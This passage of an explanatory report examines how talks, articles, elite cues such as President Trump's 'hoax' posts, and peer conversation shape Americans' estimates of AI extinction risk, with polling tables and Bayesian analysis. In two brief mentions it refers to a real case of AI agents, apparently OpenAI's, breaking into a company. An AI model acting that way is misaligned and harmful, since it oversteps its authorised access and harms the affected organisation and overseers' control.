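| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These groups began with similar estimates, so the experienced listeners had as much room to change theirs as the newcomers did. The most likely explanation is that the experienced listeners had already heard the arguments and taken them into account. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were also better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but the fall in experts' estimates comes from two people.

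People who choose to spend a weekday evening hearing that everyone will die are not typical of the public. Their median estimate beforehand was 50%, while AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. The rise can still be real for this audience, but a less interested one might have responded differently. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the published rise is too large.

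There was also no control group. Some people change their answer when asked the same question an hour later, whatever happened in between. Surveying a similar audience before and after a talk on an unrelated subject, such as black holes, would have shown how much of the change came from asking twice. That control group would not have solved demand effects, in which participants guess what answer the researcher wants and give it. Anyone who had just listened to Soares knew which way he hoped their answers would move. Anonymity reduces the pressure, as Kestin and Soares point out, but people may still give the answer they think is wanted. Soares also co-wrote the paper about his own talk. The authors disclose this, and their table of results by familiarity lets readers adjust the headline figure downward, but an outside team would have been preferable.

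### Earlier before-and-after studies

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, used the same design with news items. Its *Paper Summary* describes a first study of 500 American and Dutch adults, recruited through Prolific in groups of 50. Each group read one article or watched one video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warnings. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

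In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items. The average estimate rose by about 11 points after a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, and by about 4 points after each of two other articles, one from Time and one from Fox News. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The group noticed that items from trusted outlets tended to have larger effects. But the content also differed between outlets, and the two Time articles produced the largest rise and one of the smallest, so trust in the outlet can't be the whole explanation.

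These studies were useful early work, but they deserve less weight than the randomized ones. They had no control group, and their scoring favoured finding an effect. Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction, before and after, and a person's awareness counted as raised if AI moved up the list or appeared for the first time. By that measure, awareness rose for 40% of people in the first study. But someone who has just watched a video about AI killing everyone will naturally think of AI when asked for causes of extinction a minute later, so the measure tests short-term memory as much as belief.

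Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) repeated the design more carefully in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views, and for most outcomes they found evidence that it makes little or no difference. To check that reading could change anyone's mind in one sitting, they also gave 97 Americans three articles on catastrophic risks. Afterwards, those readers saw AI's effect on society less favourably. The evidence for this change was very strong, with the data about 147,000 times more likely if there was a change than if there was none, though that figure does not measure the size of the change. The result was inconclusive on whether humans could lose control of AI, the question closest to advanced AI risk. Readers also had less confidence in safety testing, but some of the drop could be because the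 researchers asked different questions on that topic before and after.

An informal poll gives a better idea of how much demand effects might contribute. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the small research group AI Impacts, describes four rounds of polling with about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI makes humanity extinct or substantially disempowers it, read one short argument, and estimated again. In the main round, 20% moved up, 15% moved down and 65% gave the same answer, for an average rise of about 1.3 points. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It was introduced like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but said only that AI might contribute a lot to music. People found it about as compelling as the real ones. It was among the three worst at raising estimates, but two real arguments did no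 better.

In the first round, AI Impacts had printed counterarguments beneath each argument, and 21 people moved down while 7 moved up. The poll was small and AI Impacts calls it scrappy, but the size of the reversal suggests that an article's effect depends heavily on what the writer leaves out.

### Whether a talk deserves that much weight

Whether people move is a separate matter from whether they should. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence ought to change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

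odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the risk is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 70% means odds of 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33. A listener at Harvard who went from 50% to 70% therefore treated what they heard as evidence 2.33 times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't. The same calculation gives smaller ratios for the other studies.

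| Change | Before | After | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares, median | 50% | 70% | 2.33 |
| Kestin and Soares, mean | 50.5% | 56.9% | 1.29 |
| Existential Risk Observatory, first study, mean | 13.5% | 20.3% | 1.63 |
| AI Impacts, main round, mean (approximate) | 24% | 25.3% | 1.07 |

These are only rough guides, because people at Harvard picked ranges, not exact figures like 50% or 70%. A move from 59% to 61% crosses the same boundary and needs a ratio of only 1.09, while a move from 40% to 80% needs a ratio of 6.

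That the talk took place is almost no evidence that the risk is real. The president of MIRI would probably have warned of extinction whether or not he was right, because sincere people can be wrong. How well his case stood up to questioning might be stronger evidence. Suppose a listener thinks that a speaker would have good answers to Kestin's objections 70% of the time if the risk is real and 30% of the time if it isn't. Hearing good answers should then multiply the listener's odds that the risk is real by about 2.33. But an experienced speaker can sound convincing for half an hour even when he is wrong. If the 30% should be 60%, the multiplier falls to about 1.17, and a listener who started at 50% should end up at about 54%.

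A large change of view is more reasonable for a newcomer, because an hour's talk may be the first serious version of the argument they hear and may summarize many books and papers. Someone who had followed the debate for years would need to hear something new to justify such a change. The familiarity table fits this explanation, since newcomers' views changed most. But the same pattern would appear if newcomers were simply easier to impress, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

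Bayes' rule also implies that a person's estimate before a talk should equal the average of the estimates they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each is. If they know the talk will raise their estimate, they should raise it beforehand. Someone at 50% who thinks the talk has an even chance of convincing them, and would go to 70% if it did, should drop to 30% if it didn't. At Harvard far more people moved up than down. One event is weak evidence, since everybody heard the same talk and it may have been unusually good. But the average estimate also rose for each of the seven items that the Existential Risk Observatory tested in April 2023. If warnings nearly always raise estimates, then people either start too low or overreact, or some of the movement isn't a change of belief.

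Repeated exposure makes overreaction more serious. If each talk multiplied a listener's odds by 2.33, four talks would take them from 50% to 97%. Multiplying this way is only valid if every talk adds independent evidence, and most talks on AI risk share their main arguments, so the listener would be counting the same arguments repeatedly. A commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* made the same objection to asking readers for a ratio per argument.

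Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which readers could easily misunderstand. It compares the observed split, in which 29 people raised their estimates and 6 lowered them, with what a coin toss would produce. It shows that the rise was not random, but has no bearing on whether AI will kill anyone.

### Which frame moves people to act

Campaigners usually want people to act, but people may not act just because they think the risk is higher. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction and more about harms closer to people's own lives. Their main evidence is that famous scientists and company heads have warned of extinction since 2023, with wide press coverage, and in their view no mass movement followed. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, while searches for "AI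 regulation" rose in August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

They offer three psychological reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and keep their existing views. People underestimate exponential growth, which makes scenarios of rapidly improving AI feel unrealistic. And people remember and engage with information better when they can connect it to their own lives, which is hard with an unprecedented event. They anticipate a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which stirred Americans by depicting nuclear war. They reply that viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities.

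They also wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 using the same maxdiff method as Blue Rose Research. Each person saw four messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children did well consistently. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

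This is good evidence about which messages Americans prefer, but a forced ranking must put something last, even if all 18 messages would spur people to act. The test had no control group that saw no message, and the researchers didn't measure whether participants later signed a petition or called a representative. Their focus groups also weaken the case for messages about jobs. Participants cared a great deal about work but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are about the misuse of advanced AI, did better than those about extinction, so the result doesn't count against every message about severe harm.

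*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, describes an Oxford master's project that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles on catastrophic AI risk. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about solutions and one went from fear to hope. The frightening article raised the share of people who gave the risk the highest rating from 2% to 9%, and it had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator, without significant differences between them. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were also slightly more inclined than the control group to look for information and start conversations about the risks.

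The frightening article still worked, which suggests that reminders of death don't make most people dismiss the message. But readers found it less credible, which offset part of its effect. The project used only one article of each kind, so something other than the emotion could explain the differences, and Johanna warns that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also measured intentions, which people often don't carry out. It shows that messages about extinction can increase support for policies, but not that extinction is the better theme, because it never tested an article about jobs or children.

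Trippenbach and colleagues may still be right about what makes people protest, but their proposal may not reduce catastrophic risk. They hope that anger about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce that risk. A voter who fears for her job may instead want unemployment insurance, and a parent may want age limits on chatbots. A government could grant both without making future AI systems easier to control. The researchers also ran their test before the summer of 2026. A message about loss of control can now include a real case of AI agents breaking into a company, though this is still remote from most people's lives.

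### How long the effects last

All of these studies measured people's answers within minutes of the message, or at most about an hour later, when an effect should be largest because the arguments are fresh and nobody has yet contradicted them. The Existential Risk Observatory didn't measure how long its effects lasted, but mentioned earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that holds here, the share that rose from 13.5% to 20.3% would fall back to about 17%, and the quarter-point rise that Hoes and Gilardi found would become hard to detect.

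Measuring how long the effect lasts would require surveying the same people again after a month or more, along with a control group, because news in the meantime could change everyone's views. Researchers would also have to account for dropouts. If people who were annoyed by the message are less willing to answer a second survey, the effect will seem to last longer than it does. The same test is worth running on chatbots, which can answer each person's objections.

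Outside these experiments, people hear warnings repeatedly and also hear replies to them. Repetition could sustain an effect that would otherwise fade, while replies could cancel it, as the counterarguments did in the AI Impacts poll. This may help explain why Americans' belief that AI could get out of control has stayed flat. One warning can briefly raise an estimate by several points, but rebuttals and forgetting can leave the national figure unchanged after a year of warnings.

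## How experts, company leaders and politicians signal what to believe

Many people never hear the arguments about advanced AI risk. They learn only that a famous scientist is frightened, or that the president is not, and go along with whichever of them they trust. Political scientists call such a signal from a trusted public figure or party an elite cue. Relying on these cues instead of studying the question is sensible on a technical subject, because few voters could check the claims themselves. The shortcut fails when the trusted person is wrong, or when people trust that person for reasons unrelated to AI.

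### Receiving a cue and accepting it

The best-known model of how cues change opinion comes from the American political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A person must first receive a message, which means coming across it and understanding it, and must then accept it:

chance of opinion change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

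People who follow politics closely receive more messages but also reject more of them, because they have firmer views and notice sooner when a message conflicts with those views. The numbers below are invented to show how the two tendencies combine.

| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting | Chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
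| Low | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

The moderately attentive group changes most, because its members hear the message fairly often and have few objections ready. Inattentive people would be easy to persuade but seldom hear the message. But if highly attentive people accepted more than one message in six, they would change more than the moderately attentive. On a subject as new as AI risk, even people who follow politics daily may lack firm views, so they could well change most.

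Zaller also argued that when leaders of both parties give the same message, attentive Democrats and Republicans move in the same direction. When the leaders disagree, attentive people recognise which message comes from their own side and accept mainly that one, so the two groups move apart. Inattentive people change less in either case. If this is right, opinion on AI risk should divide by party once party leaders take opposing positions, and the gap should be widest among people who follow politics closely.

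### From the 2023 statement to the "hoax"

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no argument, so any effect it had on the public came from who had signed it. But Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, publicly dismissed fears that AI would wipe out humanity. Neither American party had adopted the warning, so loyal Democrats and Republicans could not learn from the news what position their party wanted them to take.

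The warnings of September 2026 were more detailed and included demands. Current and former employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said that AI could kill everyone. A senior researcher there put the chance at roughly 10% within a decade, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and Blaze Media reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

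President Trump replied on 14 September with posts on Truth Social, his social network. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how he grouped fears about AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, all of which he calls hoaxes, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. The same day he told a conference of technology investors by phone that "the robots will not be taking over". David Sacks, his AI adviser, and Sacks's podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season. Trump had long opposed AI regulation, but now he also gave his supporters a simple party cue that believing the warnings meant siding with Democrats.

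Five days later, Trump posted that the hoax had begun with attacks on data centres. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, checked this against a New York Times/Siena poll of 1,503 likely voters. Among them, 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed building data centres, which is hard to explain if the opposition is a Democratic invention.

Many Republican politicians did not repeat the cue. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story. Senator Thom Tillis said "It's not a hoax" and advised anyone telling the president otherwise to look at what Anthropic and other companies had seen. Senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator John Kennedy spoke of "the Terminator risk", meaning systems that no longer work for people. Senator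 Josh Hawley had already introduced a bill with a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, to have the government evaluate advanced systems. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, headlined a Washington forum on AI with Sanders on 15 September, according to Common Dreams.

The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, defended Trump by saying that the hoax was only the claim that everyone will be dead in ten years, and he noted that the predicted catastrophe had come up 49 days before an election. A Republican who listened to Johnson could agree with the president and still think AI is dangerous. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes other Republicans in Congress who went further and dismissed the warnings as a way for the companies to make money. The dozen or so Republicans who disagreed with Trump are a small share of the more than 250 in Congress, and lawmakers who disagree with a president make better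 news than those who stay quiet. Republican voters who followed the news closely would have heard both messages from their own party. In Zaller's model, that should weaken the split between the parties, though a president's words reach far more people than a senator's.

### Warnings from people who sell the product

A company head who calls his own product dangerous appears to be speaking against his interest. People generally find such statements more believable than self-praise, because a speaker would be unlikely to make them if they were false. Whether this applies to AI depends on what listeners think the company gains from the warning.

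Two people can reason correctly from the same warning by a chief executive and still reach different conclusions, because they disagree about the speaker's motives. Suppose each thinks there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe. The first believes that warnings hurt sales and invite regulation, so she thinks a chief executive would be 60% likely to issue one if the danger were real and only 10% likely if it weren't. The warning is then six times as likely if the danger is real, and by Bayes' rule her estimate should rise to 40%. The second believes that warnings are good business and puts those probabilities at 60% and 50%, so his estimate should rise only to about 12%.

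There are two main accounts of how warning about AI could benefit the company that does it. The warning may work as an advertisement, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. It may also lead to rules that large companies can afford and smaller rivals can't. Sacks and his co-hosts favoured a version of the second account when they linked the warnings to growing competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. Trump asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies. He meant this to raise suspicion, but if the rules would cripple the companies, asking for them is good evidence of sincerity. To discount the warnings, a sceptic therefore has to argue that the rules would help the companies that want them.

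Reassurances call for the same skepticism. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers and would lose business if they slowed down. A listener who ignores Amodei because he has money at stake should be equally wary of Huang when he plays down the danger. Costly actions are more informative than statements from either side. An employee who resigns in protest gives up a salary, and a company that delays a profitable product gives up revenue, whereas publishing an essay requires almost no sacrifice. Even so, people who make these sacrifices sincerely can be wrong, and a company's warning can still be true if it helps sales.

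Americans do not trust AI companies much. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among Republicans the share fell from 41% to 35%, still above the national figure. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that people think companies promote AI for reasons ranging from making everyday tasks easier to replacing human workers. Alvanetta Alexander, a nurse and Democrat interviewed for an Atlanta Journal-Constitution poll of Georgia voters, said that companies left to regulate themselves "largely" do so "toward their own interest".

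These questions measure trust in what companies do with AI, not in what they say about its dangers. Low trust could lead people to dismiss a warning as marketing. It could also lead them to believe it, because someone who already thinks a company is reckless will take its warning as an admission. To find out which is more common, pollsters would have to ask people whether they believed a particular warning and why they thought the company gave it.

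### Whether opinion has divided by party

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* (2023) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults in which Trump voters were more likely than Biden voters to see AI as a threat to humanity. The poll ended about two weeks before the 2023 statement. Progressive Review's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reprints a Pew analysis that found Republicans had been more concerned since 2021, but the two parties were equally concerned by June 2025.

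Several organisations asked about AI between February and July 2026. YouGov (2026) asked whether it was advancing too quickly, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about its impact over ten years, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked how risky it was for society. After the warnings, YouGov ran a new poll for The Economist, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and AP-NORC ran a poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

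| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI threatens humanity's future | 60% (Biden voters) | 70% (Trump voters) | The Hill |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | Progressive Review |
| February–March 2026 | AI's impact over ten years will be negative | 45% | 38% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | YouGov |
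| July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% (Harris voters) | 61% (Trump voters) | Blaze Media |
| 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | AP-NORC |
| 9–13 October 2026 | High risk of human extinction from AI | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |

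The gaps are clearly larger in the later polls, but most of the questions differ, so the table can't show how much any one gap grew. So many people agree that AI is at least somewhat risky that there is little room for the two sides to differ, while "very serious" separates the alarmed from the merely uneasy. The Politico poll of 13–15 September shows how much the cut-off matters within a single question. In that poll, 17% of each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding those who saw a significant risk gives 43% of Harris voters and 34% of Trump voters, and also adding those who saw a moderate risk gives the figures in the table. A reporter could therefore accurately give the gap as zero, nine or eleven points.

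This may also explain why CBS News reached a different conclusion. It said of its 16–18 September poll, conducted by YouGov, that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". Within days of that poll, another YouGov poll, for The Economist, found a 24-point gap on very serious risks. Opinion can hardly have divided that fast. CBS was commenting generally on optimists and pessimists and gave no percentages by party, and its comment would be a fair description of gaps of about ten points.

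The questions about speed are the closest match between the earlier and later polls. YouGov found a five-point gap between the parties at the start of June, and AP-NORC found a 22-point gap in late September. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 17-point increase. If each poll included about 400 people from each party, the 95% margin of error for the change in the gap would be about nine points.

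The two questions still differ in wording, since YouGov said "advancing" and AP-NORC said "developing", and the organisations recruit respondents differently. A noticeable group of YouGov's respondents were also unsure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for almost everyone. This can't explain why the share of Republicans who said "too fast" was 66% in the YouGov poll but 54% in AP-NORC's, because making unsure Republicans choose could only have kept YouGov's figure the same or raised it. However, AP-NORC's respondents chose "too slow" more often (8%, against 1% in the YouGov poll). A real fall among Republicans is therefore likely, though its size is uncertain.

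The parties differ somewhat more on policy than on the danger itself. In the Politico poll, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted to pause development. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports Politico's finding that Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of China, which may explain part of the difference.

In two polls, majorities of both parties wanted more AI regulation, though the Democratic majorities were much larger. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more government regulation rather than leaving companies to regulate themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times,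 most people in both parties also called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Trump's position on regulation was therefore a minority one even within his own party.

All of these splits are among Americans, and there is no reason to expect the same division in countries where the main parties have not taken opposing sides on AI.

### What may have caused the gap

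Part of the division between liberals and conservatives appears to predate Trump's hoax posts of 14 September, though the posts may have added to it. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. In the new poll, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. The gap opened because liberals became more worried, while conservatives hardly changed. The article was online by 15 September, so YouGov probably interviewed most or all of the new poll's respondents before Trump's posts.

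Earlier in 2026, YouGov also asked about "a technology" ending the human race. Even though the question didn't name AI, 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. Many respondents presumably had AI in mind, but their answers could also reflect broader unease about technology companies or the people in power.

Liberals had several possible reasons to worry more. Trump had championed AI since returning to office, and people often move away from a position when a politician they dislike adopts it. About two-thirds of Democrats were also highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment in September 2026, up from about half in 2025, according to an Associated Press poll that Common Dreams quotes. This could have made them readier to believe other bad news about AI. YouGov's question about concern doesn't separate feeling from estimated probability, so some of the change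 may be only in feeling.

The decline in the share of Republicans who think AI is moving too fast fits the hoax explanation better. It is the only result here in which Republicans became less worried, and it appeared after the posts. But the two polls were almost four months apart, and much else happened in between. Some Republicans may also have said the pace was about right mainly to support the president, without changing their minds about AI.

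Opposite movements of this kind could also help explain why the national figures have been stable. The share of Americans who believe that AI could get out of control was 62% in both August 2025 and October 2026. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, an eight-point rise among Democrats and an eight-point fall among Republicans would have left the total unchanged. Reuters/Ipsos would need to compare the two polls by party to check this.

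Trump's influence on opinion about AI also has limits. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 80% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. The gap may partly reflect how the two groups feel about him in general, but it suggests that a large minority of Republican voters would not simply adopt his view of AI. Party cues are also weak, because many people trust neither party on the subject. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small lead in September on which party likely voters trusted more to handle AI. In October, ABC and its partners found that Democrats led 26% to 19% among all adults, while 49% trusted neither party. Because the two polls covered different groups, they don't necessarily show a reversal.

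Random assignment is the best way to separate the effect of a cue from everything else in the news. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used it to study issues other than AI in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). They told some Americans, chosen at random, that Trump supported the liberal position on a policy, and told others that he supported the conservative one. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position the researchers attributed to him, and those who knew little about politics were among the most likely to do so.

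That last result follows from Zaller's model, though it may seem to contradict it. An experiment shows everyone the message, so the chance of receiving it is close to 1 and only acceptance matters. With the invented numbers above, the inattentive group would change the most of any group in an experiment, at 0.6, and the least in ordinary life, at 0.06. Experiments can therefore greatly overstate how much a president's post changes the views of people who rarely follow the news.

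The same method would work for AI risk. Researchers could show one group Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax, a second group Tillis's reply and a third group neither, then ask everyone how likely they think a catastrophe is. They could also give everyone the same warning but vary whether they attribute it to a chief executive, a university scientist or a Republican senator, to measure how much the messenger matters. The results would have been easier to interpret before September 2026. Many participants, including some in the group shown neither statement, have now already heard the real ones, so differences between the groups would probably understate the effect of hearing them for the first time.

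## How people check their beliefs against those around them

People who hear a frightening warning about AI often mention it to others before settling on a view, and the reactions help them decide whether to take it seriously. This is an example of social reality testing, which means checking a belief by seeing whether the people one considers relevant peers share it. Psychologists have studied it since the mid-twentieth century, mostly with much simpler topics than AI.

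### Why agreement stands in for proof

In a 1950 paper, "Informal Social Communication", the American psychologist Leon Festinger placed beliefs on a scale according to how far the physical world can settle them (the blog post *Informal Soc-Com*, 2016, quotes the paper at length). A person who thinks a surface is unbreakable can hit it with a hammer, and if it shatters, other people's opinions won't matter much to her. A person who thinks the country would be better off if the loser had won the election can't run such a test, so how valid her belief feels depends on whether the people around her share it. In *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954), Festinger proposed that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions. According to the encyclopedia entry *Social Comparison Processes*, they try objective means first and, when they have none, compare themselves with other people, preferably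 similar ones.

Some beliefs about AI are easier to test than others. Anyone can check whether a chatbot writes decent poems, but only the catastrophe itself would settle whether a far more capable system would kill everyone. The extinction question is therefore near the hard-to-test end of Festinger's scale. By his reasoning, people should depend on one another more for their views on extinction than on chatbots.

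Festinger thought people need agreement from particular groups, not from everyone. In his example, a member of the Ku Klux Klan needs other Klansmen to agree with him, but doesn't need a northern liberal to. He admitted that it was difficult to determine independently which groups matter for a given person and opinion. This is a serious gap, because the theory can explain almost any result if researchers choose the relevant group after seeing the result.

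According to self-categorization theory, which the British psychologist John Turner and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, people sort themselves and others into categories, and the situation affects which category they use. A woman may think of herself as a nurse at work and as a Republican during an election. She expects to agree with people in the category she is using, as long as they are all judging the same thing. If they disagree with her, she becomes uncertain. She can then change her mind, try to persuade them, conclude that they were talking about something else, or decide that they don't belong in her category on this subject. Disagreement with outsiders troubles her less because she expects it.

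If Turner was right, President Trump's "hoax" posts could have had an effect beyond his supporters' trust in him. By blaming Democrats for the panic, he may have led some Republicans to think about AI as Republicans rather than as parents or workers, and so to look to other Republicans for agreement. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI.

Curtis Hardin and Tory Higgins argued in 1996 that a private impression seems subjective until someone else confirms it, and then it seems like a fact about the world. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine developed this idea in *Shared Reality* (2009), arguing that sharing a reality takes more than copying other people's behaviour. Two listeners who applaud the same speech share a reality only if each takes the other's clapping as a sign of real approval. "Reality" here means what feels real, and people may prefer less accurate knowledge if it gives them a stronger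 sense of knowing.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments on the saying-is-believing effect. A participant reads an ambiguous description of a person, then describes that person to a listener who supposedly likes or dislikes them. Speakers slant their descriptions to suit the listener, and their memories of the original text later shift in the same direction. The shift tends to be weaker or absent when the listener belongs to another group, as Turner's theory would predict. *Creating shared reality in interpersonal and intergroup communication* describes ways to produce the effect with such listeners by making their judgements seem more valid. Someone who plays down an article about AI for sceptical friends might later remember it as less alarming than it was, but the experiments tested impressions of people, not estimates of risk.

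### Information and standing

In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people go along with a group. They may treat others' views as evidence, because others may know something they don't (informational influence), or they may fear that they will lose standing if they dissent (normative influence). Someone who agrees only to keep the peace may give a different answer to an anonymous pollster.

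Solomon Asch's line experiments, from the early 1950s, are the best-known demonstration of people going along with a group. Asch showed a group of male students one line and asked which of three others matched it in length. All but one were working for him, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the real participant's turn. People who judged the lines without a group got fewer than 1% wrong. The 123 real participants went along with the group in about 37% of their answers on the rigged rounds, although roughly a quarter never did. When participants could write their answers privately, errors fell to about one in eight answers. Having a single ally who answered correctly cut errors by about three-quarters.

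Participants made about two-thirds fewer errors when they wrote their answers privately than when they spoke them aloud, which gives a rough idea of how much of the effect was normative. The remaining errors may have come from participants who wondered whether their eyes were wrong, though some may still have felt awkward about disagreeing on paper. In a 1996 review of 133 similar experiments from 17 countries, Rod Bond and Peter Smith found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s and that it was higher in more collectivist countries.

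An older experiment by Muzafer Sherif is a closer match for AI risk than Asch's, because Asch's participants could see the right answer. In a completely dark room, a stationary point of light seems to move. Sherif asked people how far it moved, and when they judged it together, their estimates converged. When he later tested them alone, they mostly kept to the group's figure, which suggests that they had come to believe it.

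### Bringing up extinction with friends

Suppose Dana, who works in a school office, reads in September 2026 that employees of an AI company think AI could kill everyone. She has no way to check whether they are right, so she posts the article in a group chat with five old friends.

If her friends are alarmed, she will probably feel surer of the claim. Some of their alarm may be informative, for instance if one of them writes software and has followed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The others may only be reacting to the article she posted. Once most of the chat is worried, a friend who finds the idea silly has a reason to keep quiet. Festinger predicted that group members mainly try to persuade whoever disagrees with them most, so he can expect a lot of replies if he speaks up.

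If her friends joke about the *Terminator* films, Dana will start to doubt herself. She might decide that the danger is far-fetched, or she might stay worried but join in the jokes, much as some of Asch's students gave answers they knew were wrong. She might also conclude that her friends know nothing about technology and look for people who do, which is one way people end up in online communities concerned with AI.

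A friend's silence is the hardest reaction to interpret, because the friend may be frightened, bored or at work. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two of the researchers' assistants, who ignored it. In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky used this experiment to argue that people are waiting for a signal that makes it socially acceptable to worry about AI. The comparison is a good account of why people stay quiet, but it assumes that the danger is real. If there were no danger, people would be right to stay calm, and their silence would look the same.

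### When a group misjudges itself

Dana's guess about what her friends think is a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe. Each of the five may be worried and mistake the others' silence for calm. This would be pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most members think.

Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller documented this among Princeton undergraduates in 1993. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reconstructs three of their studies. In one, 132 students rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student was. They typically thought the average student was more comfortable than they were. Another study asked 94 students about a ban on beer kegs. Those who wrongly believed their view was unusual were less inclined to act on it and felt more alienated. Misperceptions can also become true.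 *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022) recounts that by December, the male students' private attitudes had moved towards the norm they had misperceived.

The spiral of silence could produce such a state. People who feel outnumbered say less, so their view seems rarer than it is, and more of the people who hold it then fall silent. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the idea in the 1970s. Middle Tennessee State University's *Self-censorship and the spiral of silence* traces it to her research on the 1965 West German election, where people's willingness to state their opinion depended on what they thought the public believed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *What If Most Americans Are Pro-Diversity After All?* (2025) describes the same spiral for support for diversity, and adds that people may act against their own values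 because they believe others don't share them.

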